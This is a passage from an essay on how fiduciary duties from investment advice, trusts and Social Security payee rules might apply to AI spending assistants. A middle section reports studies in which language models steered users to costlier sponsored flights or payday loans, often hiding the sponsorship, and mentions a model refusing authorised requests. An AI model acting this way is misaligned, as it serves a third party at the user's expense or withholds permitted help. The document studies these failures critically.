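If Schwab had explained this candidly, it might have had a reasonable defence. A client who would have paid 0.3% elsewhere may be no worse off with free management and some idle cash. But she would need to know the cost to make that comparison, and Schwab had advertised that there were no hidden fees. Under the 2019 interpretation, the firm would also have to show that the portfolio was in her best interest, which would be hard because its own analysis suggested otherwise.

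### Whether the duty changes what advisers do

Evidence on this comes mostly from annuities, insurance contracts that people buy for retirement, often through a broker who earns a commission. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2022), Egan, Ge and Tang studied variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments inside them. Insurers typically paid brokers more to sell the more expensive ones. Sales were about five times as sensitive to the brokers' financial interests as to the investors'.

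In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would have made brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement accounts. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%, and insurers offered relatively more low-expense ones. These findings come mainly from comparing one market before and after the rule, so other changes in those years could explain some of the fall. An appeals court struck the rule down in 2018.

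*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, a 2019 working paper by Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, compares annuity sales on either side of state borders, where customers are similar but courts differ on whether brokers are fiduciaries. The duty raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points a year, or $250 on an investment of $100,000.

The usual objection to a stricter duty is that advisers have to document more and give up commissions, so they may raise their fees or drop small clients. Britain banned commission on most retail investment advice from the end of 2012, and several large banks stopped advising customers with modest savings around then. Bhattacharya and colleagues examined whether the duty worked by raising costs, which would push some firms out, or by directly restraining bad advice. Their model and data pointed to direct restraint. However,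 they studied annuity buyers, so they couldn't count the people who never found an adviser willing to take them on.

Disclosure alone has a weaker record. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each got a suggestion from an "adviser" who had examined the jar closely. The suggestions averaged about $16 when the researchers paid advisers for accurate guesses, about $20 when they paid for high guesses without telling the guessers, and about $24 when they paid for high guesses and told them.

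The guessers did discount the advice after the warning, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than they had without the warning. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect their advice to be discounted, and because they may feel that the warning entitles them to. The advisers in this experiment had no reputation to protect and no regulator, so disclosure may do less harm in practice. Still, the experiment shows that a client can know about a conflict and be unable to correct for it. She would need to know how much the conflict had biased the advice.

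### How a provider could earn money from sellers

A spending assistant's provider could take a commission on each sale, charge sellers for a better position in its product listings, run advertisements, or send users to its own shop. All four practices are familiar from search engines and supermarkets. They matter more when the assistant also makes the purchase, because the user no longer compares the products herself.

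Advertising has already reached AI assistants. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), Google put advertisements in its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. The ChatGPT advertisements reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

A shop's assistant has the clearest conflict of interest. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, report that Walmart's chief executive told investors in April that shoppers who used Sparky, its AI assistant, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. This doesn't prove that Sparky caused the extra spending, since people planning a large shop may be more likely to ask for help. Still, Walmart presented the figure to investors as good news, whereas a fiduciary managing the teacher's grocery budget would have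 to find out whether she needed the extra goods.

Charging the user directly removes the sellers' payments, but a percentage fee would create another conflict. An investment adviser paid this way earns more when the client's savings grow, while a spending assistant would earn more when the user spends more. At 2% of purchases, the assistant would earn $24 in a month when the teacher used her whole $1,200 budget and $18 in a month when she needed only $900 of it. A flat subscription avoids this conflict because the fee is the same in both months.

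The objection about cost also applies here, because advertising pays for people who can't or won't subscribe. But a platform that sells plans both with and without advertisements doesn't simply pass the savings on. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how such platforms set prices, finds that weaker cheap plans can help a platform charge more for the version without advertisements, since subscribers are less tempted to downgrade. Loyalty could then become a premium feature, whereas an investment adviser owes the same basic duty to a client with $5,000 as to one with $5 million.

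### Experiments with sponsored products

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do when a company asks them to favour its sponsors. Each model played a travel assistant. Its system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before the user writes anything, encouraged but didn't order it to favour certain airlines. A user then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar unsponsored one at little more than half the price.

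Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. A model might infer that a richer person minds the price less, but a human agent who spent an extra $600 of a client's money for that reason would have a weak defence.

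When users had already asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, GPT-5.1 also brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves, but when models mentioned a sponsored flight, they didn't disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time. A check for factual errors would therefore have passed most of these replies.

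Many models recommended fewer sponsored flights when the instructions told them to act only for the customer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended more in nearly every condition, and often chose the sponsor more than 90% of the time. A provider therefore can't assume that an instruction about the user's interests will have the intended effect, and has to test it on the model it uses.

Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. These rates depend partly on which AI model classifies the replies. With three different classifiers, the average for the same replies was 47%, 65% and 71%. GPT-4o favoured sponsors 45% of the time, down from roughly 71% in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model between the two studies.

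The researchers also varied the commission. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising it from 1% to 20% changed the sponsored rate by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The model's recommendations were evidently not based on comparing the website's profit with the user's loss. In these tests the sponsored flight cost around $1,350 and the other around $600. A user who took the advice would pay about $750 more, and the website would earn about $270 at the highest commission or $13.50 at the lowest. A cap on commissions would probably do little to protect users of a model like this.

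A short request from the user had a much larger effect. Asking the model to put every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one cut the sponsored rate from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to make such requests is the strongest remedy they measured. But the request works partly because it tells the model which flight to choose, and a user who wants the best sofa for her living room can't replace her judgment with "the cheapest". She also has to know that the sponsorship might exist. If she delegated the purchase fully, she would need to make the table a standing instruction and trust the provider not to override it.

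The worst results involved loans. When instructed to promote payday lenders, the two OpenAI models brought up payday lending in all 200 replies to a user in financial distress, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted keywords, so the totals may include a few replies that warned against the loans. In the original study, GPT-5.1 recommended such a loan 71% of the time. The teacher's mandate forbids borrowing, and that rule would stop the loan if software outside the model enforced it.

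These experiments all measure how models respond when a company wants them to favour sponsors, but they can't show how often companies want this. They also test only recommendations, not purchases, and most of the models have newer successors. Even so, the results weaken the argument a provider might make that ordinary training to be helpful already makes its assistant loyal.

### What providers promise

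The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative has tried writing the duty into a contract. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, one document setting out duties of loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure, and another listing the user's spending limits, approved vendors and preferences. An AI judge passed the model on 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business scenarios. In the failures he highlights, the model was too cautious and refused requests the user had authorised.

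Only three of the 47 scenarios tested whether a payment from a vendor influenced the decision. The model passed all three, but an agent that sided with the vendor half the time would also pass all three one time in eight. The tests show that a developer can measure loyalty, but they provide very little evidence yet of how a model would behave when a vendor's money is involved.

Greenwood also surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None included a defined duty of loyalty or a commitment to manage conflicts of interest. Some companies have made narrower promises in announcements. OpenAI said in January 2026 that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and Anthropic said in February that Claude would stay free of advertisements.

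Commissions are harder to separate from the service. When OpenAI introduced its checkout button, it said that merchants would pay a small fee on each sale and that the fee would not influence product results. It also said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider whether each offered the button, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI's stated reason was convenience, and a quicker checkout does benefit users. But OpenAI earned the fee only on sales made through the button, so favoring merchants who offered it also served OpenAI's interests. A delegate who has a good reason for a choice that also earns him money can be biased without realizing it.

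### The $425 offer

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give an example in which a user asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $450 from one seller and $425 from another, and buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

The purchase would look fine to the user, because it is the right item and cost $50 less than her limit. Even an approval step such as ChatGPT Wallet's might not help, since it shows her the basket she is about to buy and not the offer the agent rejected. Riedl and Desai argue that training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless doesn't cover this case, because the problem comes from a third party, the company that deploys the agent and can influence it.

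Under the trustee's rule, the company would have to hand over whatever the seller paid it. Under the adviser's rule, it could keep the money if it had disclosed the deal and the user had agreed, but it would still need to have chosen the $450 offer for a reason that served her, such as faster delivery or a longer guarantee.

Passing the commission on to the user can remove the conflict, because the company then has no reason to prefer either seller. If the seller pays 6%, or $27, and the company credits it to her, the item costs her $423, which is less than the $425 offer. At any commission below about 5.6%, the $425 offer remains cheaper. The credit also gives the user a discount that she might not have been able to negotiate herself.

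This works less well for other kinds of income. The provider can't easily credit an advertiser's monthly payment or its own shop's profit to one user, because neither belongs to a single purchase. It could at least keep the list of paying sellers away from the model that chooses, since mentioning sponsors in the instructions was enough to change many models' recommendations. Bias could still enter in other ways, such as through the provider's choice of which shops the assistant can search. To check the whole system, an auditor could assign sponsors at random, as Wu and colleagues did with airlines. If purchases then moved towards whichever shops were listed as paying, the auditor would have evidence of disloyalty.

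## Trustees who spend money on someone else's behalf

A portfolio manager buys investments and leaves the client to spend the proceeds. Many trustees also decide what to pay for, such as a new roof, a dentist's bill or a year at college. Lawyers call a payment out of a trust a "distribution", and choosing distributions is much closer to a spending assistant's job than managing a portfolio is. A trustee can also fail by spending too little, which a portfolio manager rarely can.

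### What the trust document allows

The most common instruction to trustees in American trusts is to pay for the beneficiary's "health, education, maintenance and support". Trustees shorten this to HEMS, according to *The Limits Of Discretion*, an article on vLex. The wording is popular partly because it avoids a tax problem. If a trustee is also a beneficiary and can pay himself whatever he likes, federal estate tax usually treats the trust's property as his when he dies. The Maine Legislature has made HEMS the default limit for trustees in that position.

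"Support" and "maintenance" generally both mean enough money to keep the beneficiary at his usual standard of living. *Discretionary Distribution Standards* (Warnick, Cooper and Schroer, 2010), a guide for Colorado lawyers, explains how the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, applies this standard. Support covers mortgage payments, property taxes and health insurance, as well as the holidays and charitable gifts the beneficiary is used to. Someone who has skied every winter can therefore have a stronger claim to a ski trip than someone who could never afford one.

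The meaning of "education" is less settled. Some courts have limited it to a child's schooling, while others have included study throughout life. The Third Restatement includes higher education and living costs while studying. The settlor, who creates the trust, can define the word in the trust document. The settlor can also widen the whole standard by adding "happiness" or narrow it to "emergency" or "hardship".

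A settlor can also give the trustee "absolute", "sole" or "uncontrolled" discretion, but the law does not take those words literally. Most states have adopted the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute. West Virginia's version, *Discretionary powers; tax savings*, requires even a trustee with absolute discretion to act in good faith and in accordance with the trust's purposes and the beneficiaries' interests.

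States and scholars disagree about how much further a court should go. The older *Restatement (Second) of Trusts* says that a trustee with absolute discretion need not act reasonably, but must still use his judgment and have a proper motive. The Third Restatement gives him more latitude but still requires him to act reasonably. Under Colorado Revised Statutes' *Discretionary powers*, a trustee does not abuse his discretion if he follows the trust's purposes, considers the beneficiaries' interests, judges honestly, and has a proper motive. New Hampshire General Court's *Discretionary Powers; Tax Savings* calls the beneficiary's interest "a mere expectancy", even when the trust includes a standard such as health, education, maintenance, and support (HEMS).

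Courts generally step in only when a trustee abuses his discretion. Warnick and colleagues list what a judge may consider, including how much discretion the trust document gives, the trustee's motives, any conflict between his interests and the beneficiaries', and whether an outside standard exists for judging his conduct. HEMS (health, education, maintenance and support) supplies such a standard, because a judge can compare a refused request with the beneficiary's past living expenses. If the trustee has absolute discretion, the judge has to rely more on the trustee's motives and on whether he considered the request at all.

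### Marsman v. Nasca

*Marsman v. Nasca* (1991), Justice Dreben's opinion for the Massachusetts Appeals Court, describes what happened to Sara Marsman's second husband after she died in 1971. Sara was wealthy from an earlier marriage. Her husband, known as Cappy, taught riding at a school in Wellesley, Massachusetts, and had let her manage the couple's finances.

Sara's will put about $65,600 in trust for Cappy, who would receive the income for life. The trustees, "in their sole and uncontrolled discretion", could also pay him from the capital for his "comfortable support and maintenance", after considering his other sources of support. Anything left when he died would go to a trust for Sara's daughter, Sally, and her family. James Farr, the lawyer who drafted the will, soon became the only trustee.

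The school retired Cappy in 1972, and he took out a $4,000 mortgage on his house to pay bills. Farr knew about the mortgage because the bank had written to him. In 1973, Cappy's income was $3,441, of which $2,116 came from the trust. The following February, Cappy told Farr he needed money. Farr sent $300 and asked him to explain in writing why he needed support. Farr also suggested that Sally receive twice as much whenever Cappy received capital, although the will kept their trusts separate. Cappy never wrote the explanation and never asked for capital again.

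By that autumn, Cappy's bank was returning his checks. He agreed to give Sally the house if she paid the mortgage, property taxes, insurance and major repairs, and he kept the right to live there until he died. Farr was the only lawyer involved, and he billed Sally for the work. He did not tell Cappy that the trust could pay the costs of the house. About 6% of the trust's original value would have covered the $4,000 mortgage.

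Farr did not inquire into Cappy's needs or other resources from 1971 until Cappy entered a nursing home in 1983. Cappy died in 1987, with more than $80,000 still in the trust. Sally had died by then, and her husband now owned the house. He sent Cappy's widow, Margaret, a notice to leave, and she sued.

The court held that Farr had breached his duty twice, by failing to inquire and by failing to pay. Even "uncontrolled" discretion required sound judgment, and Farr could not judge soundly without knowing how Cappy was living. The court cited an earlier case, *Old Colony Trust Co. v. Rodd*, in which a trustee had sent questionnaires to possible beneficiaries but didn't follow up on incomplete answers. The trustee also argued for saving the money in case the beneficiaries fell ill, but the court in *Rodd* held that possible illness in old age didn't justify persistent stinginess towards people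 the trust was supposed to support.

Margaret did not get the house back, because Sally and her husband had paid for it by meeting its expenses for years and knew of no breach. Instead, the court ordered that the money left in Cappy's trust be used to pay his estate whatever Farr should have paid him so that he could keep the house, and it left the trial court to work out the amount. Cappy's approval of Farr's accounts did not defeat the claim, because he hadn't known he could ask for capital to pay for the house.

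Farr paid nothing towards the loss. The will contained a clause, which he had drafted, making a trustee liable only for "willful neglect or default". The trial judge thought it unjust to let him rely on this clause, but the appeals court enforced it. The court found no evidence that he had abused Sara's confidence to get the clause into the will, and it did not consider his conduct reckless or in bad faith. That was a generous view of a trustee who had made almost no inquiries for 12 years. The money came instead from the trust for Sally's family, which would not have received it if Farr had done his job.

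Farr apparently stole nothing, and a reviewer looking for unauthorised payments would have found little to question. A provider could make the same mistake with a spending assistant if it measured success mainly by how far the user stayed under budget. The assistant might skip the teacher's new glasses, delay a repair and report the unspent money as a success.

### A request for $4,000

Suppose the teacher has died and left $200,000 in trust for her grandson. Whatever remains when he dies will go to his sister. The grandson is 23 and asks for $4,000 to take a bookkeeping course. He earns $36,000 a year and has $9,000 in savings, and his employer will refund $1,500 if he passes.

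Under HEMS, the trustee first has to decide whether the course counts as education. If the trust document doesn't define "education", a course leading to a recognised qualification has a good claim, unlike a weekend of wine tasting. The trustee should ask what the fee includes, what the grandson hopes to do with the qualification, and whether the grandson will lose wages while studying. He should also ask about the grandson's income, savings, debts and other help. The employer's refund would eventually reduce the cost to $2,500, but someone still has to pay $4,000 at the start.

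Whether the $9,000 counts against him depends on the trust document and the state. The Second Restatement suggests that a trustee needn't consider a beneficiary's other resources, while the Third requires the trustee to consider independent income, annuities, court-ordered support and income from the trust. The trustee may also consider savings, depending on how easily the beneficiary can use them and what the trust is for. Under a Mississippi provision in PocketLaw's *Relative to exercise of powers over discretionary and other interests*, trustees in most cases need not consider the beneficiary's resources unless the trust says otherwise.

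Even where the grandson's savings count, he may not have to spend them first. Day Pitney, a law firm, describes a Massachusetts appeal about a widow who was trustee and lifetime beneficiary of a trust. She had paid herself about $214,000 of capital for her expenses, and a beneficiary who stood to inherit the rest objected that she had assets of her own. She won because the trust allowed payments for her "support in reasonable comfort and maintenance" and did not require her to exhaust those assets. The grandson's $9,000 equals three months of his pre-tax pay. A trustee could reasonably treat that money as an emergency fund and pay the whole fee, or pay part of the fee and expect him to contribute.

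| | Health, education, maintenance and support | Absolute discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the course | Whether it counts as education under the document | Whether paying for it would serve the trust's purposes |
| What to ask | Cost, purpose, income, savings, debts and other help | Enough about the course and the grandson to make a real judgment |
| His other resources | Follow the document, then state law | The same, usually with more freedom over how much weight to give them |
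| A lawful refusal | The course falls outside "education", or he can afford it and the trust counts his resources | The trustee honestly prefers to save the money for the grandson's first home |
| An unlawful refusal | The trustee asks nothing, or saves everything by habit | The trustee dislikes the grandson's girlfriend, or never considers the request |

A trustee with absolute discretion could probably refuse the $4,000 for the course because of the first home, even if most people would have paid it. Refusing would be harder under HEMS, because the settlor told him to provide for education and he would be putting a different goal ahead of it. Absolute discretion would also let him pay for something HEMS would not cover, such as a year of travel, if he honestly thought the teacher would have wanted it.

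The sister's interest matters under both standards. A trustee must treat beneficiaries impartially, which means fairly in light of the trust's purposes, but not necessarily equally. If the teacher wrote that her grandson's education came first, the sister can't object merely because the fee leaves $4,000 less for her. But if the sister is also the trustee, she benefits from a refusal, so a court would have reason to examine it closely.

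The Uniform Trust Code requires the trustee to keep adequate records but doesn't prescribe a form for each decision. For this request, a careful trustee would keep the grandson's application, the course details and the financial information he supplied. The trustee would add a dated note of the clause he relied on, the resources he counted and his reason for the amount. He should also write a note if he refuses, because a refusal, unlike a payment, may leave no other record, and the grandson would then have little to show a court.

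### Social Security's representative payees

The US government runs a much larger system for spending other people's money. When the Social Security Administration (SSA) decides that someone cannot manage their benefits, it appoints a "representative payee" to receive and spend the benefits for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration Representative Payees* (2025) counts about 5.7 million payees, who managed $81.4 billion for 7.7 million people in fiscal year 2024. That is roughly $880 a month per beneficiary, fairly close to the teacher's $1,200 household budget.

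Just over half of beneficiaries with representative payees are children. Only 2.0% of adult Social Security beneficiaries had a payee in December 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2025). Family members serve as payees for more than 85% of all beneficiaries who have one. Most payees need no training and cannot charge a fee.

A payee may use the money only for the beneficiary, in ways the payee judges to be in the beneficiary's best interests. Under the Social Security Administration's *What are the responsibilities of your representative payee?* (2006), payees must also keep the benefits separate from their own money, with an exception for spouses and parents who live with the beneficiary. They must report changes that could affect the benefits and account for their spending when the agency asks.

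The payee must first meet the beneficiary's current needs, which include food, shelter, clothing, medical care and "personal comfort items". He can then support the beneficiary's legal dependents. He can pay off old debts only if the beneficiary's current and foreseeable needs are covered, and he should save what is left.

The Social Security Administration's *Use of benefit payments* illustrates these rules with a man in an institution whose brother is his payee. The brother usually keeps back $25 a month for the man's personal needs and sends the rest of the benefit to the institution. One month the brother buys him $29 shoes, takes him to a $3 film and gives him $3 for the canteen, so the institution gets $10 less than usual. The agency considers this proper. Although the prices are decades old, the example is a better guide than a list of permitted goods because it shows that a payee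 can spend a little on the man's enjoyment before paying all of a large bill.

Payees can also refuse a beneficiary's request. If a beneficiary complains that his payee covers household expenses and his personal needs but won't buy a large-screen television, SSA staff may treat the complaint as unfounded.

Many payees must send the agency a written account every year. According to a Social Security Administration filing, the agency interviews a payee in person if it finds the answers in the account unacceptable and can't resolve the problem. Spouses, parents with custody and some other relatives don't have to submit an account, but they must keep records in case the agency asks for them. State advocacy groups also visit larger payees, such as organisations serving 50 or more beneficiaries, at least every four years.

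The rules are sensible, but audits have found serious failures in enforcing them. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Allegations of Representative Payees’ Misuse of Benefits* (2023) examined a random sample of 100 from 14,877 pending allegations and found that staff had failed to investigate 81 of the 100 properly or promptly. The auditors estimated that the agency had mishandled 12,050 allegations and paid about $186 million to payees who might have been misusing benefits. These were allegations, so nobody knows how much of the money payees misused. In one case, the agency recorded an allegation in March 2020, had not investigated it by July 2023, and had paid the payee $44,474 since the alleged misuse began.

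Confirmed misuse did not always lead to repayment either. In 36 of 50 cases where the agency had started trying to recover money, it had not taken the steps needed to recover a total of $119,730. In 19 of the 50, it had also failed to reissue money it owed to the beneficiaries' estates. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Representative Payee Reviews and Educational Visits* (2024) found similar gaps after inspections. In 16 of 30 sampled reviews, auditors found no evidence that staff or the visiting organisations had taken all the required action on the problems identified.

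Staff have recorded an average of 11,329 misuse allegations a year since 2011, or about one for every 680 current beneficiaries. That is a small number for a system of this size, but it doesn't show how common misuse is, because many beneficiaries are young children or adults who may not notice misuse or be able to report it.

The computer system didn't remind staff about unresolved allegations, but one of the agency's ten regions regularly asked for a list of those more than a year old. That region had four allegations awaiting a decision, while the other nine averaged 5,425. The regions may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough that such a simple step seems worthwhile. Similarly, if a provider's software flagged unusual purchases, someone would have to act on the flags by a deadline, and a supervisor would need to see which were overdue.

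### Whose purposes the delegate serves

Cappy did not choose Farr and could not dismiss him just because he was unhappy with him. He also had to accept Sara's decision that whatever he didn't need would go to her daughter's family. Even if every beneficiary of a trust created by a will wants to end it, the purpose for which it was created can prevent that. CALI's *Modification and Termination of Trusts*, from a law textbook, gives the example of a trust left by a parent to pay for children's education.

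Someone with a representative payee is in a different position, because the money is his own benefit payment. But the agency that pays it decides whether he needs a payee and chooses who it will be. He can appeal both decisions, and while he is capable he can name up to three people he would prefer. He may still have to accept the payee's judgment that he doesn't need a purchase he wants, such as a new television.

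The teacher would choose her assistant to serve her own purposes and could stop using it, so a trustee's power to refuse shouldn't carry over to the assistant. The grandson's trustee may turn down a motorcycle because the teacher left the money for education. If the teacher wants a motorcycle for herself and can afford it, her assistant can tell her about the insurance or remind her of the limit she set last month, but once she has changed the limit, no settlor's wishes take priority over hers.

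Several other trust rules depend on the trustee serving someone else's purposes. Courts give trustees room to interpret a settlor's words partly because the settlor is often dead, whereas an assistant can usually ask the user what she meant. The duty to balance a beneficiary's needs against those of the next person in line doesn't apply when all the money belongs to the user. An assistant also shouldn't hold her to her accustomed standard of living, since she may decide to live more cheaply or more extravagantly. It should consider her savings when planning her budget, but they aren't a reason to refuse her something she has asked for.

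The duties to inquire, be honest, keep records and keep the principal's money separate apply no matter who set the purpose. The court's treatment of Cappy's approvals also applies here. If the teacher approves a monthly summary without knowing that the assistant passed over a cheaper supplier or a refund she could have claimed, her approval shouldn't count as consent to the loss.

An assistant can be in a trustee's position when the person who sets it up is not the person it buys for. Suppose a daughter sets one up to buy food and clothes for her father, who has dementia, using his pension. He may be unable to change her instructions or switch the assistant off. If she stands to inherit his savings and tells it to save as much as possible, following her instructions could leave him without a winter coat. Here the assistant should follow rules closer to the payee's, putting his current needs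 first and reporting its spending to someone other than his daughter.

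## Reports to the client and the right to revoke

The father with dementia needs somebody else to read his assistant's reports and step in if they look wrong, but investment clients have to do both themselves. They are legally entitled to regular reports and, in most cases, have a broad right to leave their manager, but many make little use of either.

### What the client hears, and when

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Status of investment advisory programs* (Rule 3a-4) requires an American client's quarterly statement to show every transaction, deposit and withdrawal, all fees and expenses, and the account's value at the start and end of the period. The firm must also write to her each quarter, inviting her to get in touch if her finances or goals have changed. The custodian must send her separate statements quarterly too, according to the SEC's *Staff Responses to Questions About the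 Custody Rule* (2020).

In the European Union, a portfolio manager must also tell a client when her portfolio has lost 10% of its value, and again at each further 10%. According to Better Regulation, a legal information service, the manager must do this by the end of the business day on which the portfolio crosses the threshold. ESMA (2017) told firms that they could not agree on a higher threshold with a client.

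The firm measures the loss from the start of the reporting period, usually three months, as Better Regulation's *Art. 62 of the MiFID II Delegated Regulation* explains. If the teacher had $400,000 at the start of a quarter, she would get a notice when her portfolio fell to $360,000 and another at $320,000. But if it lost 9% in each of four quarters, she would have about $274,000 left after a year without getting a notice.

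The British government removed the 10% depreciation notification rule for ordinary savers from 18 January 2023, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. When markets became volatile in 2020, some clients had received several notices, according to HSBC's *Your Investments*. The regulator, the FCA, then let firms send just one per reporting period if they also pointed clients to general market updates. The FCA's *10% depreciation notifications* says these updates should help people make a considered decision "rather than act on impulse".

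Some evidence supports the worry about impulse. In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), Thaler, Tversky, Kahneman and Schwartz had volunteers divide money between two simulated funds. Those who saw their results most often took the least risk and earned the least. A client with a discretionary manager can do little about a bad week in the markets except sell. She would benefit more from prompt notice that her fees had risen or that the manager had broken one of her restrictions.

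Trustees report less often. The Uniform Trust Code requires a report at least once a year to beneficiaries who are receiving money or could receive it. The report lists the trust's property, debts, income and payments, and what the trustee charged. If it adequately discloses a possible breach and states the deadline for suing, the beneficiary normally has one year to sue. A beneficiary who doesn't read the report can therefore lose a claim she didn't know she had.

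A manager also has to monitor the account between reports, and the SEC says the extent of this duty depends on the scope and length of the relationship. An adviser who charges a yearly percentage of the assets has a relatively extensive duty to monitor, while one who writes a single financial plan for a one-time fee probably has none unless he agreed to it. The adviser and client may agree on monthly or quarterly checks, but the adviser must fully explain the schedule, including whether he will check the account in between if markets move, and the client must consent.

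Monitoring includes checking whether the client still has the right type of account. If she pays 1% a year for active management and her adviser has barely changed the portfolio in three years, he should consider whether a cheaper arrangement would suit her better, even though that could cost him his fee. By the same reasoning, a shopping assistant with a monthly subscription should check whether the user's $99 delivery membership still saves her money. An assistant she used once to buy a lamp would have no such duty after the lamp arrived.

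### Who can end the arrangement

A principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, even if she promised not to. Section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) provides that the authority ends when she tells the agent, "notwithstanding any agreement." If the teacher had promised to keep her manager for five years and dismissed him after two, she might owe him damages, but he could not keep trading her account.

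The main exception to the right to revoke is a power given as security. A borrower might pledge shares for a loan and give the lender the power to sell them if she doesn't repay. She can't withdraw that power on her own, because it exists to protect the lender. This could matter if an assistant's provider also lends a user money for purchases. The provider might take an irrevocable power to collect repayments from her account, but that shouldn't stop her from withdrawing the assistant's separate authority to shop for her.

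Advisory clients can generally leave without a penalty. In a 1987 letter to National Deferred Compensation, SEC staff wrote that an adviser may not fairly charge fees that penalize a client for ending the relationship. A client who pays $1,500 in advance for a quarter and leaves after one month should get about $1,000 back. Investors in private funds often have less freedom, because the fund's terms can lock up their money for a year or more.

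The right to revoke varies most among trusts. Under the Uniform Trust Code, the person who creates a trust can revoke it unless its terms say she can't, while under English law she can revoke it only if its terms allow it. Beneficiaries of an irrevocable trust have to rely on other powers. An American court can remove a trustee for a serious breach or for persistently failing to do the job. It can also do so at the request of all the main beneficiaries, if removal would serve them best and fit the trust's purposes, and a suitable replacement is available.

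Under English law, beneficiaries can sometimes end a trust. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a will left East India stock in trust for Daniel Vautier, and the dividends were to build up until he turned 25. He asked for everything at 21, and the court let him have it because nobody else had an interest in the property. The rule also applies to groups, so if the teacher's grandson and his sister were both capable adults and nobody else could ever benefit, they could together end the trust and divide the money as they liked.

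American courts usually give more weight to the wishes of the person who created the trust. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a father left his son $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. The son was the only beneficiary, but the highest court in Massachusetts refused to let him take the money early.

### When the principal can no longer decide

A person has to understand what she is doing to revoke an authority, so an ordinary power of attorney ends when she loses that ability. The Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023) lists the principal's incapacity, death and revocation as events that end the agent's authority with respect to anyone who has notice of them. Under the American Law Institute's version, incapacity ends the authority only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found her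 incapable. Dementia usually develops over years, so an honest relative acting as agent may not know when his authority ended.

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act avoids this problem by making a power durable unless the document says otherwise. Under the D.C. Code, the holder's authority under a durable power doesn't expire with time unless the document sets a limit. It ends if the principal revokes it, or if the holder dies, resigns or becomes incapacitated. If the holder is the principal's spouse, a filing for divorce or legal separation normally ends it too.

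A durable power therefore has the weakest reporting of any arrangement in this section, just when the principal most needs reports. The Uniform Act requires the holder to keep records, but she need not show them to anyone unless a court, the principal, the principal's guardian or one of a few others asks. A son who suspects his sister of misspending their mother's money generally has to ask a court to review what she has done.

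A spending assistant would have the same problem. It could keep buying for a user who no longer remembers setting it up, or for one who has died, until someone told the provider or the bank blocked the card. To guard against this, users could name a second person, while they are well, to receive the assistant's reports and decide whether that person may also stop it.

### Why clients stay

If an independent custodian holds a client's assets, she may only need to withdraw her manager's permission to trade in order to leave him. If the manager's own firm holds them, she has to move the account. American brokers usually transfer ordinary shares and funds within about a week. A fund that only the old firm offers may not be transferable, and if it can't be transferred, she has to sell it.

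Selling can be expensive. Suppose the teacher's $400,000 portfolio includes $100,000 of gains, the new manager wants to replace all of it, and she pays tax at 15%. She would owe $15,000. If the new manager charges half a percentage point less, she saves about $2,000 a year and needs seven and a half years to make up the tax. The true cost is smaller if she would have owed much of that tax later anyway, but switching means she owes it this year.

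Records can also get lost when a client moves her account to a new firm. American brokers must pass on the purchase prices of most shares bought since 2011, which the new firm needs to work out tax. But no rule requires the old manager to pass on what he has learned about the client, such as why she refuses to sell her late sister's shares.

Many clients never compare these costs. Login records give some idea of how closely they follow their accounts. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2016) found that American retirement savers logged in 9.5% less after the market fell, when their accounts were most likely to contain bad news. People can also log in without reading or understanding anything, so the share of clients who properly check their accounts is probably lower than the login data suggests.

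Investors are also slow to leave poor performers. In *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, Sirri and Tufano (1998) found that American investors poured money into the previous year's best share funds but withdrew it from the worst much more slowly.

Staying with a manager isn't always a mistake, though. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) studied about 3,400 pension funds and similar institutions, which have staff to watch their managers. Where fired managers could be compared with their replacements, the institutions would have done about as well if they had kept the managers they fired. Past returns are a poor guide to future ones, but high fees tend to stay high, so a client with ten minutes for her statement should spend them checking the fees.

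### Cancelling on the 10th

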